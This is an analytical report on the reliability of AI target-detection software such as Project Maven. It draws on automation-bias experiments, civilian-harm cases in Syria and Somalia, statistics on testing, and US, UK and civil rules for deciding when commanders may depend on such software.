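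Every group of pilots noticed every failure when they were not busy, but when they were busy, both unreliable alarms left them worse off than no alarm. Pilots who had heard many false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, and several more to confirm that the alert was real. Pilots whose alarm tended to miss failures looked as soon as it sounded, but between alerts they watched the gauges more than pilots with no alarm did. They also found only 61 per cent of the camouflaged objects, against 89 per cent for pilots with no alarm, though that difference could be chance because each group had only about ten people.

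The alarm in this experiment monitored the aircraft rather than the video, but a person using a video detector is in much the same position. A rescuer who has dismissed 50 boxes drawn around rocks will be slow to examine the next one. An analyst who knows that the software misses people will keep watching the whole feed, so the software saves no labour.

Designers usually set alarms to avoid misses and accept more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found some support for this practice in 2007. Student pilots did a steering task while an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time warned them of aircraft on a collision course. When the aid gave four false alarms for every miss, the pilots complied with its warnings less readily than when it gave equal numbers of each, but they judged conflicts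 more accurately and steered better.

This result probably differs from the drone study's because most of these alerts were still right. Of the 80 aircraft in each run, 46 were real conflicts, and the aid gave 42 true alerts and 16 false ones. The detector in the rocket-launcher example gives eleven false alerts for every true one, so Wickens and Colcombe's result is no reason to expect the same patience from the person checking its alerts.

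### When an aid is worse than none

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies, with 35 comparisons between people who had an imperfect aid and people who had none. The benefit of the aid rose steadily with its reliability, and below about 70 per cent reliability people did worse with the aid than without it. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough. They estimated the threshold at 65 per cent, with wide uncertainty. The two estimates are compatible, and neither marks a sharp boundary.

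According to Wickens and Colcombe, people may go on depending on an aid that is less than about 75 per cent reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it. Wickens and Dixon found this mainly when people were busy. Following even a poor aid leaves them some attention for other work.

A reliability of 70 per cent would be a poor pass mark for a surveillance detector. Reliability in these studies is roughly the share of all the aid's verdicts that are right, and the events were common. When launchers are rare, a program that never reports one passes easily, and so does the rocket-launcher detector, even though it gives its user a great many false alarms.

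### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran a test closer to the checker's job with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets compared a pictured aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. Once a cadet had answered, an AI or a human analyst usually offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under, with some university education, who had taken the same test in nine countries in 2022.

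The researchers counted errors only in the easier rounds, where people could see enough to work out the answer. Across all trials in those rounds, including those where the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong AI identification in 3.9 per cent and members of the public in 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and teaching about AI may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. Skill at the task may also explain it. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77 per cent right and the public got 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

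Both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that distrust was far more common than automation bias. This figure probably overstates distrust, because "rejecting" advice meant not switching answers, and a cadet who already agreed with the AI had nothing to switch. All the easier rounds with AI advice should add up to about 524 cadet trials (236 × 5 × 4/9). The analysis contains 516, close to that total, so it seems to count many cadets who already agreed with the AI as having rejected its advice.

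The cadets treated human and AI advice much alike, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing" (8.5 per cent of trials, compared with 4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible when such descriptions are true. In the experiment, however, the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. In service, the description would come from the people who built or bought the software, and they would have described the program in the Air Force's missile test very favourably.

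The test was also easier for the checker than most real work. Everyone saw the picture and committed to an answer before getting the AI's advice, and nobody was tired or had a second task. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because people never had the chance to act when the AI gave no advice.

### Checking less with practice

People tend to check software's output less as they gain experience with it. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 students controlled a simulated surveillance drone with a joystick. In each of 100 ten-second trials, they had to keep a drifting circle on a cross-hair and report any person in a set of four photographs. An aid announced "danger" or "safe". To check the photographs themselves, they had to leave the steering task. They learned their score after every trial.

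The aid was right 80 times in 100. Its alarms were right 70 per cent of the time and its "safe" verdicts 84 per cent, and it missed 11 of the 32 people. Between the first 25 trials and the last 25, the share of alarms that the students accepted without checking rose from 29 to 54 per cent, and the share of "safe" verdicts rose from 44 to 65 per cent. The number of students who accepted more than 90 per cent of "safe" verdicts without checking rose from eight to 20, out of 41.

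Even if the students had spotted everyone in the photographs they opened, this change would have raised the share of people missed from about 15 to 22 per cent (the aid's 34 per cent miss rate times the share of its "safe" verdicts that nobody checked). But their detection scores hardly changed, because the scoring also rewarded speed. Their steering improved a lot, so skipping the check was a reasonable choice given the points on offer. An analyst who has to write reports and answer messages in a chat room while watching a feed faces the same trade-off, but missing a person may have much worse consequences than losing five points.

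A person can become worse at catching errors as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Raising a detector's accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent removes nine-tenths of its errors, but the person checking it may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

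### Noticing that the software has got worse

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment on whether people notice when a detector they are used to gets worse. Sixty people inspected pictures of phone screens for scratches with an aid that was at first right 75 or 90 per cent of the time. After they had got used to it over at least 60 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. They pressed a button if they thought it had got worse.

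The researchers fitted a curve for each length of time, of the form

*P*(reported) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bL*)),

where *L* is the loss in percentage points. After 100 trials with the aid that began at 90 per cent, *a* was −2.36 and *b* was 0.514. The table applies their fitted values to each size of loss.

| Chance that a typical person has reported a decline | No decline | 5 points | 10 points |
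|---|---|---|---|
| Aid first 75% reliable, after 20 trials | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| Aid first 75% reliable, after 100 trials | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| Aid first 90% reliable, after 20 trials | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| Aid first 90% reliable, after 100 trials | 9% | 55% | 94% |

After 100 trials, half the people would report a decline if the less reliable aid had lost 2.5 points or the better one 4.6. After 20 trials, the loss would have to be 16 to 18 points, which is more than the experiment tested. The 2.5-point figure overstates how well people detected a decline, since nearly a third of those using that aid reported one when there had been none.

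People did fairly well, considering how little evidence they had. An aid that is right 90 per cent of the time has about a 7 per cent chance of making 15 or more errors in 100 trials, so nobody could be sure that a few extra errors meant its accuracy had fallen.

But they checked every verdict against the picture, knew that a decline was possible, and had to look for one as part of the task. A drone unit that checks only its alerts never sees the launchers that the system missed. Even if the unit could find out about all 20 launchers that pass its camera each day, it would need five days to collect 100 cases.

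Judging a detector is also hard when every error is visible. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants saw pictures of railway tracks beside copies in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job. In the first experiment, 33 participants rated 48 sequences of ten pictures each. A video had told them that the AI's only task was to find people and that it could not assess danger. Even so, their ratings depended most on how close the people in the pictures were to the tracks.

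Ignoring a detector's harmless misses wastes information about its weaknesses, even though it is natural to care more about a missed person on the rails than one on the platform. If the software overlooks a man in dark clothes on the platform, it may later overlook him on the track, and an operator who dismisses the first miss will not report the weakness. Drone crews could make the same mistake by reporting only the errors that nearly caused harm.

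Müller also describes an earlier fault-finding experiment in which the AI sometimes missed a fault and highlighted a fault-free area in the same picture. Together, the two errors hurt people's performance more than the sum of their separate effects. A wrong box may draw the eye away from what the software missed, so drawing boxes on live video can weaken the analyst's own search.

### The van at Barisha

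On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the American surveillance was on his compound. Shabibi (2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was a van carrying three men. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died, and Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right hand. Barakat says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

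The US military rejected his claim, saying the van had shown hostile intent by coming towards American troops and ignoring warning shots. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) draws on the military's own review, which NPR obtained by suing the Pentagon. According to the review, troops watched the van drive 165 metres along the road to the compound and did not try to stop it. An aircraft then fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of it. At 15 miles an hour, the driver had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

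NPR found no evidence in the review that the men were fighters beyond the judgement troops made in those moments. A pilot thought a second explosion showed there were weapons in the van, but the reviewers could not establish what it was. They did not contact Barakat. Photographs of the wreck lacked metadata, the embedded record of when and where they were taken, and the reviewers counted this against the claim. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by a member of Airwars, points out that most social media companies strip metadata automatically. By 2024 Central Command was conducting a second review, according to NPR (2024). Shabibi reports that the military never released the results.

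If Manson's account is right, the software did what supporters of assistance want from it by correctly detecting a vehicle that people had overlooked. People still had to judge who was in it, and they had well under a minute, since the 165 metres took about 25 seconds at 15 miles an hour.

The troops had reason to fear the vehicle, which was approaching them in the dark, past a junction where American forces had fought moments earlier, and could have carried a bomb. They might have seen it and fired even without Maven, so the case doesn't show that the software caused the deaths. But it does show that a human decision between detection and attack may add very little when the person has no more information than the software and no time to get any. In such conditions, each extra detection creates another chance for a hurried mistake.

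### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

The same joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars also looked for a wider pattern. Maven's software reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson's book, as cited in Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026). Airwars had counts of alleged American strikes for the two years on either side. The last row is derived from the investigation's figures, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

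| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier average death toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The change from one strike in seven to one in five could be chance. With so few strikes, a gap that large would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the true rate had stayed the same.

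The rules for strikes changed before Maven, though Maven might still be responsible for the number of strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About* quotes Donald Bolduc, who commanded American special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, as saying that they worked to "a lesser burden of proof" after the declaration. Shabibi also notes that officers lower in the chain of command could then approve strikes.

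The War Horse reports at least 19 strikes in 2016, 38 in 2017, 48 in 2018 and 61 in 2019. The number doubled in 2017, before Maven could have had much effect, and then grew by about a quarter a year. The "before" period in the Airwars comparison also includes about eight months under the looser rules. If the periods were split at the rule change instead, the contrast would probably be at least as strong, and much of it would have nothing to do with Maven.

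Special operations forces in Somalia soon disconnected the first version of the software, so for part of the "after" period nobody may have been using Maven. According to Manson's book, the earliest models were less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain and at times less than 10, though these figures are not specific to Somalia. Switching off such a poor aid was probably good judgement rather than algorithm aversion. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes the software assisted, so outsiders cannot separate them from the rest. The records may also not be uniform, because the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*.

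Shabibi acknowledges most of this and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI across enough cases. He concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that it reduced civilian harm. The Somalia figures support that conclusion, but they are equally weak evidence that Maven increased harm.

### What the US military says, and what it records

US Africa Command disputes the scale of the harm. By mid-2020 it had acknowledged killing four civilians in Somalia, while Airwars put the number between 68 and 140, according to The War Horse. General Stephen Townsend, then its commander, said that his forces "do everything in our power to avoid civilian casualties". Researchers found that the command had assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya from 2016 to 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses. Palantir told the investigation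 that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

The military has given confusing answers about whether the software played a part in any given strike. In February 2024 American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that computer vision had helped identify the targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car, and the military later sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used", then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

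These answers count against the argument that Maven's data tags make decisions easier to investigate. If Central Command cannot tell two years later which strikes used the software, either the tags no longer exist or the investigators don't consult them. Without knowing which strikes used it, the military cannot work out how often its checkers stop an error.

The human check also matters legally, even when it is done badly. In November 2026 governments were deciding at the United Nations whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, reports that systems like Maven would fall outside the treaty because the UN definition covers only systems that both select a target and strike it. The software would therefore stay outside the treaty even if an officer approved 500 targets without looking at them.

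### Which checks add protection

What a checker can catch depends first on what the checker looks at.

| What the checker does | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a map symbol or a score | Catches those that contradict other information | Catches none |
| Examines the picture behind each alert | Catches many, given time and a clear picture | Catches none |
| Searches the raw feed independently | Catches many | Catches those that a person can see |
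| Reviews a random sample of recordings later | Too late for the mission | Too late for the mission, but reveals how common they are |

During a mission, only an independent search of the raw feed protects a commander against misses. It works best if the person searches before seeing the software's boxes. The West Point cadets, who had to answer before seeing the advice, rejected most of the wrong advice. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it doesn't show how much the order helped, but writing down an answer takes little effort. Searching the feed takes a lot of effort, so a unit can reserve it for the stretches of road where a miss would do the most harm.

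Having enough time is the condition with the best experimental support. The same pilots who noticed every failure when they had little else to do noticed about half when they were busy with the camera and had a poor alarm. A unit can work out in advance how many alerts its checkers can handle. If a proper look takes 90 seconds, one checker can handle 40 alerts an hour. If the software raises 60, the checker will have to skip 20 or rush all 60. Adding checkers or raising the alert threshold will help, but urging checkers to be careful won't give them more time.

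Sources disagree about how rushed checking gets in war. Airwars quotes an Israeli intelligence source who spent 20 seconds on each person proposed by Lavender, a program that used data about people to identify suspected members of Hamas. He felt he had "zero added-value as a human". Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that commanders had chosen what level of confidence to accept. That would make commanders more responsible, but it wouldn't improve the check. If the rules tell a checker to pass everything above a certain score, taking more care won't change which targets pass.

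A checker therefore also needs the authority to refuse, including when they can't tell what the target is. The evidence for this comes more from cases and common sense than from experiments, where participants lost nothing by refusing. At Barisha the troops treated a van that failed to stop as hostile, so uncertainty counted against the men inside. In Uruzgan somebody noticed children, but that did not stop the attack. It helps if no strike goes ahead when a request is unanswered or doubtful, though that default could give a launcher time to fire.

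Requiring more people to approve the output helps much less. If three officers approve the same close-up in turn, each knowing that the last one agreed, they will probably miss the same errors. A confidence score beside the picture gives the checker new information only if the score is calibrated for current conditions. Judging by the cadets, training may help, but even a trained analyst can't see a truck that is outside the frame.

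A unit can test its own checks by planting errors in the queue, such as old recordings of farm trucks labelled "rocket launcher", and counting how many the checkers miss. It can also remove the software's boxes from recordings of known targets to see whether anyone notices the targets. Both tests also improve the checking itself, because people watch better when there is more to find. The planted cases take up some of the checkers' time and must never reach anyone who could act on them. The commander then learns how many errors the checkers catch, a figure no armed force has published for Maven or any similar system.

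## How reliable must the software be before commanders depend on it?

A commander who knows how often the software errs, and how many of its errors the checkers catch, still has to decide whether that is good enough. The commander cannot decide this from a single accuracy figure, because the answer depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

### The cost of a false action and the cost of a miss

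Suppose software reports a rocket launcher, and *p* is the chance that the report is right. If the commander acts and the report is wrong, the cost is *C*_false. If the commander does nothing and the report is right, the cost is *C*_miss. On average, acting costs (1 − *p*) · *C*_false and doing nothing costs *p* · *C*_miss, so acting is the better choice when

*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss).

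The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If striking the wrong vehicle is 20 times as bad as letting a launcher go, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95 per cent. In a mountain search, missing a target is the worse error, because a victim who is ignored may die, while sending a team to look at a rock wastes an hour. If ignoring a victim is 200 times as bad, the threshold is 1/201, or about half a per cent. The Croatian search software's marks were right 7 per cent of the time, which is well above the threshold for a rescue but far below the one for a strike.

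The strike threshold is very hard to reach when targets are rare. In the rocket-launcher example, only one alert in twelve was correct. For 95 per cent of alerts to be correct while the detector still finds 18 of the 20 launchers, it could raise no more than about one false alarm a day among the 9,980 other vehicles, which means its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.009 per cent. The detector's own confidence score can be used as *p* only if it is calibrated for that day's conditions.

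Besides striking or ignoring the report, a commander can often look again. Suppose losing a launcher does 1 unit of harm, a false strike does 20, and a second look settles the question but takes time and attention equivalent to 0.1 units. Striking at once is then better than looking again only if *p* is above 99.5 per cent, and ignoring the report is better only if *p* is below 10 per cent. A *p* of 95 per cent is therefore not enough to justify skipping a useful check while one is still possible.

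Deciding how bad each error is requires a moral judgement, and many officers would refuse to put a value on a civilian's life. The formula is still useful to them because it shows how a decision weighs the two errors. An officer who strikes at 80 per cent confidence is treating a false strike as at most four times as bad as a miss.

The law of war limits these choices but sets no numerical threshold. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which most states have joined but the United States has not, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. It also requires them to presume, when in doubt, that a person is a civilian. The first duty makes it hard to justify skipping a feasible check, whatever the score. The second means that *p* must be the chance that the target is lawful, not the chance that the label is right.

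### When the software reports nothing

The convoy commander relies on the software reporting nothing, so the miss rate matters most. Suppose one road in 20 has an armed vehicle waiting beside it, and an ambush would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay. By the same reasoning as before, the convoy should go only if the chance of an ambush is below 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

If the detector misses 10 per cent of vehicles and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of empty roads, the chance of an ambush on a road with no report is

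(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.5 per cent,

and the convoy can go. Heavy noise made one detector miss 97 per cent of vehicles. At that rate the same calculation gives 5 per cent, which was the risk before anyone searched the road. The cut-off for this convoy is a miss rate of about 19 per cent. A detector that misses one vehicle in ten sounds poor, but here it is good enough, provided that the figure of one in ten holds on that road on that day.

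### How many trials it takes

Suppose a different decision requires a miss rate below 1 per cent. Testers drive trucks past the sensor and count the misses. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of *n* independent trials without a miss would be 0.99^*n*, which first drops below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. After 299 trials with no miss, the testers can be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 1 per cent. For any other rate ε, the number is

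*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε), or roughly 3/ε.

A single miss makes the trial considerably longer.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed if none is missed | Trials needed if one is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

These are minimum figures, and adequate software often fails such a short test. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, has a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. One that misses 0.1 per cent has a 74 per cent chance. A longer trial that allows a few misses is fairer to the developer. For the convoy, a trial would need roughly 110 trucks to reject software that misses 19 per cent of them and usually pass software that misses 10 per cent.

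Passing a test in one set of conditions is weak evidence that a detector will pass in others. Three sensors, four seasons and five kinds of terrain make 60 combinations, and 299 trials in each come to 17,940. Even then, a detector slightly below the required standard in all 60 would pass about three of the tests by luck. To be 95 per cent sure about all 60 at once, testers would need 706 trials in each, or 42,360 altogether.

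The list of conditions should include differences among the targets. Abraham and colleagues describe research by Wilson and others, who found that detectors were worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin, both by day and at night. The training data included about three and a half times as many people with lighter skin as with darker skin. A rescue service that measured only average performance would not know which people its software tends to miss.

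A unit that tested the software on real launchers as they drove past, at 20 a day, would need 15 days for 299 trials and about two and a half years for 17,940. False alarms are much quicker to test because the same camera films nearly 10,000 other vehicles every day. This may be one reason developers know more about their software's false alarms than about its misses.

### What counts as a trial

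A truck that stays in view for 40 seconds appears in 1,200 frames, which looks like enough for four tests. But results from neighbouring frames tend to agree, for the same reason that misses cluster. Statisticians allow for this with a correlation ρ between results within a group. A group of *m* results is worth only

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.9, the 1,200 frames are worth 1.1 trials. Even at 0.5 they are worth only two.

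The same problem arises on a larger scale if all 299 trials use one truck or take place on one afternoon, because they then test the software on only that truck or in only that afternoon's weather. In the earlier example, one day in ten is foggy and the model misses every truck on foggy days. A test on a single day has a 90 per cent chance of not revealing the problem, however many trucks take part. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one foggy day, the testers need 29 days, far enough apart that one spell of weather doesn't cover them all.

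A sensible trial therefore counts encounters rather than frames, with a different vehicle, place and day each time as far as the budget allows. The testers also have to decide before they start what counts as a failure, because the calculation is no longer valid if they can later excuse a miss on the grounds that the truck was "unusually dirty".

### Why an update reopens the question

Retraining adjusts a network's internal numbers all at once, so a new version may find more trucks in snow but miss some in sand that the old version found. Reliability measured in trials of the old version may therefore not hold for the new one. Maven's developers updated its first software six times in about eight days, and repeating 17,940 trials after each update would have required more than 100,000 trials in total.

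Recordings make it manageable to retest the software after an update. If the testers keep video of 5,000 past encounters, they can run the old and new versions on it overnight and have a person examine only the cases where the results differ. This quickly shows whether the update has broken something that used to work. It can't show how the new version performs in conditions that nobody recorded, and it loses its value if developers train on the recordings or tune the software to them. The testers therefore need to withhold some recordings from the developers and add new ones regularly.

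### What military rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" in the weapons. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive specifies no error rate itself, but it tells a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

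U.S. Defense Department policy requires the standard of testing to match the potential consequences of an unintended attack. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defense secretary can waive this when the military need is urgent. After a software change, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work. They must also confirm that engineers can retrain the system quickly. This requirement is sensible, but it makes it more likely that units will soon be using a version that differs from the one in the original trials.

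Much sensor software falls outside the directive, which excludes unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. A detector that identifies targets for the crew of an armed Reaper would probably count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which doesn't need the senior review. The directive would not cover the same detector on an unarmed drone, even if a commander relied on it when sending a convoy down a road. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would bring much more of this software under the directive.

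On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI for national security within 120 days, but allows officials to classify them. The trials described above measure only what the memorandum calls reliability, which is performing as required under given conditions, and not robustness, which includes performing outside the intended conditions.

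Congress may write some of this into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft Senate defence bill that would require weapons to record how they selected targets and would set up a register of failures and near misses. The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and it was uncertain whether the Senate text would reach final passage. The article also reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, although the Senate bill makes that office responsible for ensuring that the systems work.

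The Pentagon's broader guidance on responsible AI, a 2021 memo, recommends testing and continuous monitoring but is not binding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of them for identifying targets or processing surveillance. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after release. Officials on four said their project's requirements did not match the memo's principles. The survey is a warning sign, but it covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, so its results may not represent the whole department.

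Britain's equivalent is Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, summarises the publication's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and quotes the related NATO principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Neither phrase gives commanders a maximum acceptable number of misses.

The vagueness is partly intentional. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that the right level of human judgement varies with the situation. That is true, and the cost threshold varies for the same reason. But a rule could still be specific by setting different limits for a rescue, a convoy and a strike.

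United Nations talks have not filled this gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states want to regulate or ban autonomous weapons, mainly on ethical grounds, but the treaty terms under discussion would not cover software like Maven.

### What civil rules require

For large airliners, civil aviation regulators expect failures that would destroy the aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, so manufacturers rely on analysis, backup systems and strict development procedures. Those procedures are difficult to apply to a neural network, because nobody can trace how it processes an image back to a written requirement.

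The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on this problem in 2024. The agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which the software will work, show that the training data cover those conditions, and estimate how well the results will carry over to new data. The guidance covers software that assists people or works in a team with them. The agency left more independent systems for later.

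Standards for driverless vehicles take a similar approach. The American standard UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The international standard ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector failing to recognise a cyclist in the image from a working camera. Neither standard sets a general pass mark for detection. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

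| Rule or guidance | What it sets | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | A process and a duty of judgement | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon |
| Pentagon memo on responsible AI | A recommended process | Project teams |
| UK JSP 936 | A process and a duty of oversight | Senior officers named for AI, and the chain of command |
| European aviation guidance | A process, alongside existing numerical safety targets | The company seeking approval |
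| UL 4600 and ISO 21448 | A process | The developer or manufacturer |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | A comparison with good drivers | The company authorised to answer for how the vehicle drives |

### Who answers for an error

The civil and military rules differ most in the last column. Under the British act, a person who has properly handed over the driving is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives, and the company is responsible instead. Military rules hold the system's users responsible. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, describe the June memorandum as placing accountability in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. However, the memorandum's clause on commanders' accountability mainly concerns free speech, surveillance and privacy, and does not mention missed or mistaken targets.

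There are good reasons to keep commanders responsible, since they choose the mission and a company can't decide how much risk to civilians an attack justifies. But a commander can usefully take responsibility only with the right information. Directive 3000.09 requires commanders to use a system consistently with its testing and certification. If a test report includes the words "effective in all weather" but the software was never trained or tested in snow, a commander who relied on it in snow has met that requirement, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the report.

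Tracking makes this harder. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones are allowed to hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander who approved an attack on the formation would be responsible for an unlawful strike on something else. Approval to attack a particular group is of little use unless the software can establish that a tank it finds later was part of that group, and trackers often confuse one vehicle with another.

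Dividing responsibility in advance could prevent everyone from blaming someone else. The testers would answer for the error rates and the conditions in which they measured them. A named approving officer would answer for the cost ratio and for judging the error rates acceptable. The commander would answer for staying within the tested conditions and for the decision itself. This only works if investigators can tell afterwards which strikes used the software, and Central Command could not tell.

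### Acceptance in four stages

These requirements form a four-stage standard. It is a synthesis of the calculations, rules and experiments, and no armed force appears to have published one like it. Parts of it already have support in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, where Sweeney (2025) argues that tests should match the level of safety a task requires and that new software should start where the stakes are low. His example is a fuel-planning tool, which should not be used for the first time on a flight across an ocean.

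In the first stage, the software runs on the live feed but nobody on the mission sees its output. Afterwards, analysts compare its detections with what the operators reported. If the operators found 80 trucks, the software found 75 and they agreed on 66, the total was probably about 80 × 75 / 66, or 91. Together they found 89, so both missed about two. This estimate assumes that their misses are unrelated. If the same trucks are hard for both to detect, the true total is higher, so the unit also needs some vehicles with GPS trackers. The software moves to the next stage when its error rates are known for the conditions in which the unit works, even if those rates are not yet very low.

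In the second stage, the software advises people who are still searching the feed themselves. Tests must measure how the whole crew performs, because an unreliable aid can leave busy people worse off than no aid. Crews with the software should find more than crews without it, at a realistic workload and without many more false reports. They should also catch most of the errors that testers plant. Sweeney suggests that engineers probe how operators use the software, as intelligence staff already do when they play the enemy while fighter squadrons plan missions.

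In the third stage, the software reports without anyone watching, and commanders start to depend on it. It may work unwatched only in combinations of sensor, season and terrain in which it has passed its tests. The highest acceptable miss rate depends on the consequences of errors, so it might be 19 per cent for the convoy and 1 per cent or less for something more dangerous. The software must also report when cloud or a lost camera prevents it from searching. Somebody continues to check random samples of the recordings.

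In the fourth stage, the software acts on its detections. Testers have to measure the whole loop, including what the wide view missed, and test it with decoys. They also have to check the permissions around the detector, where mathematical proof can replace many of the trials. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, built a software copilot for a small passenger aircraft flying among tall buildings, where GPS becomes unreliable. The copilot compares GPS with a laser scanner and motion sensors, warns the pilot if they disagree, and waits for an answer. The researchers proved that in their model the aircraft never switches to another sensor if the pilot disagrees with the warning. Writing the requirements precisely enough to prove them also exposed mistakes in the design.

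A proof of this kind covers every case in the model, which no set of test flights could do. It doesn't show that the pilot is right to reject the warning, or that a detector recognises trucks. The researchers also assumed that the pilot always responds. They left late or missing responses for later work, although these are the most important cases for a drone that may lose its link.

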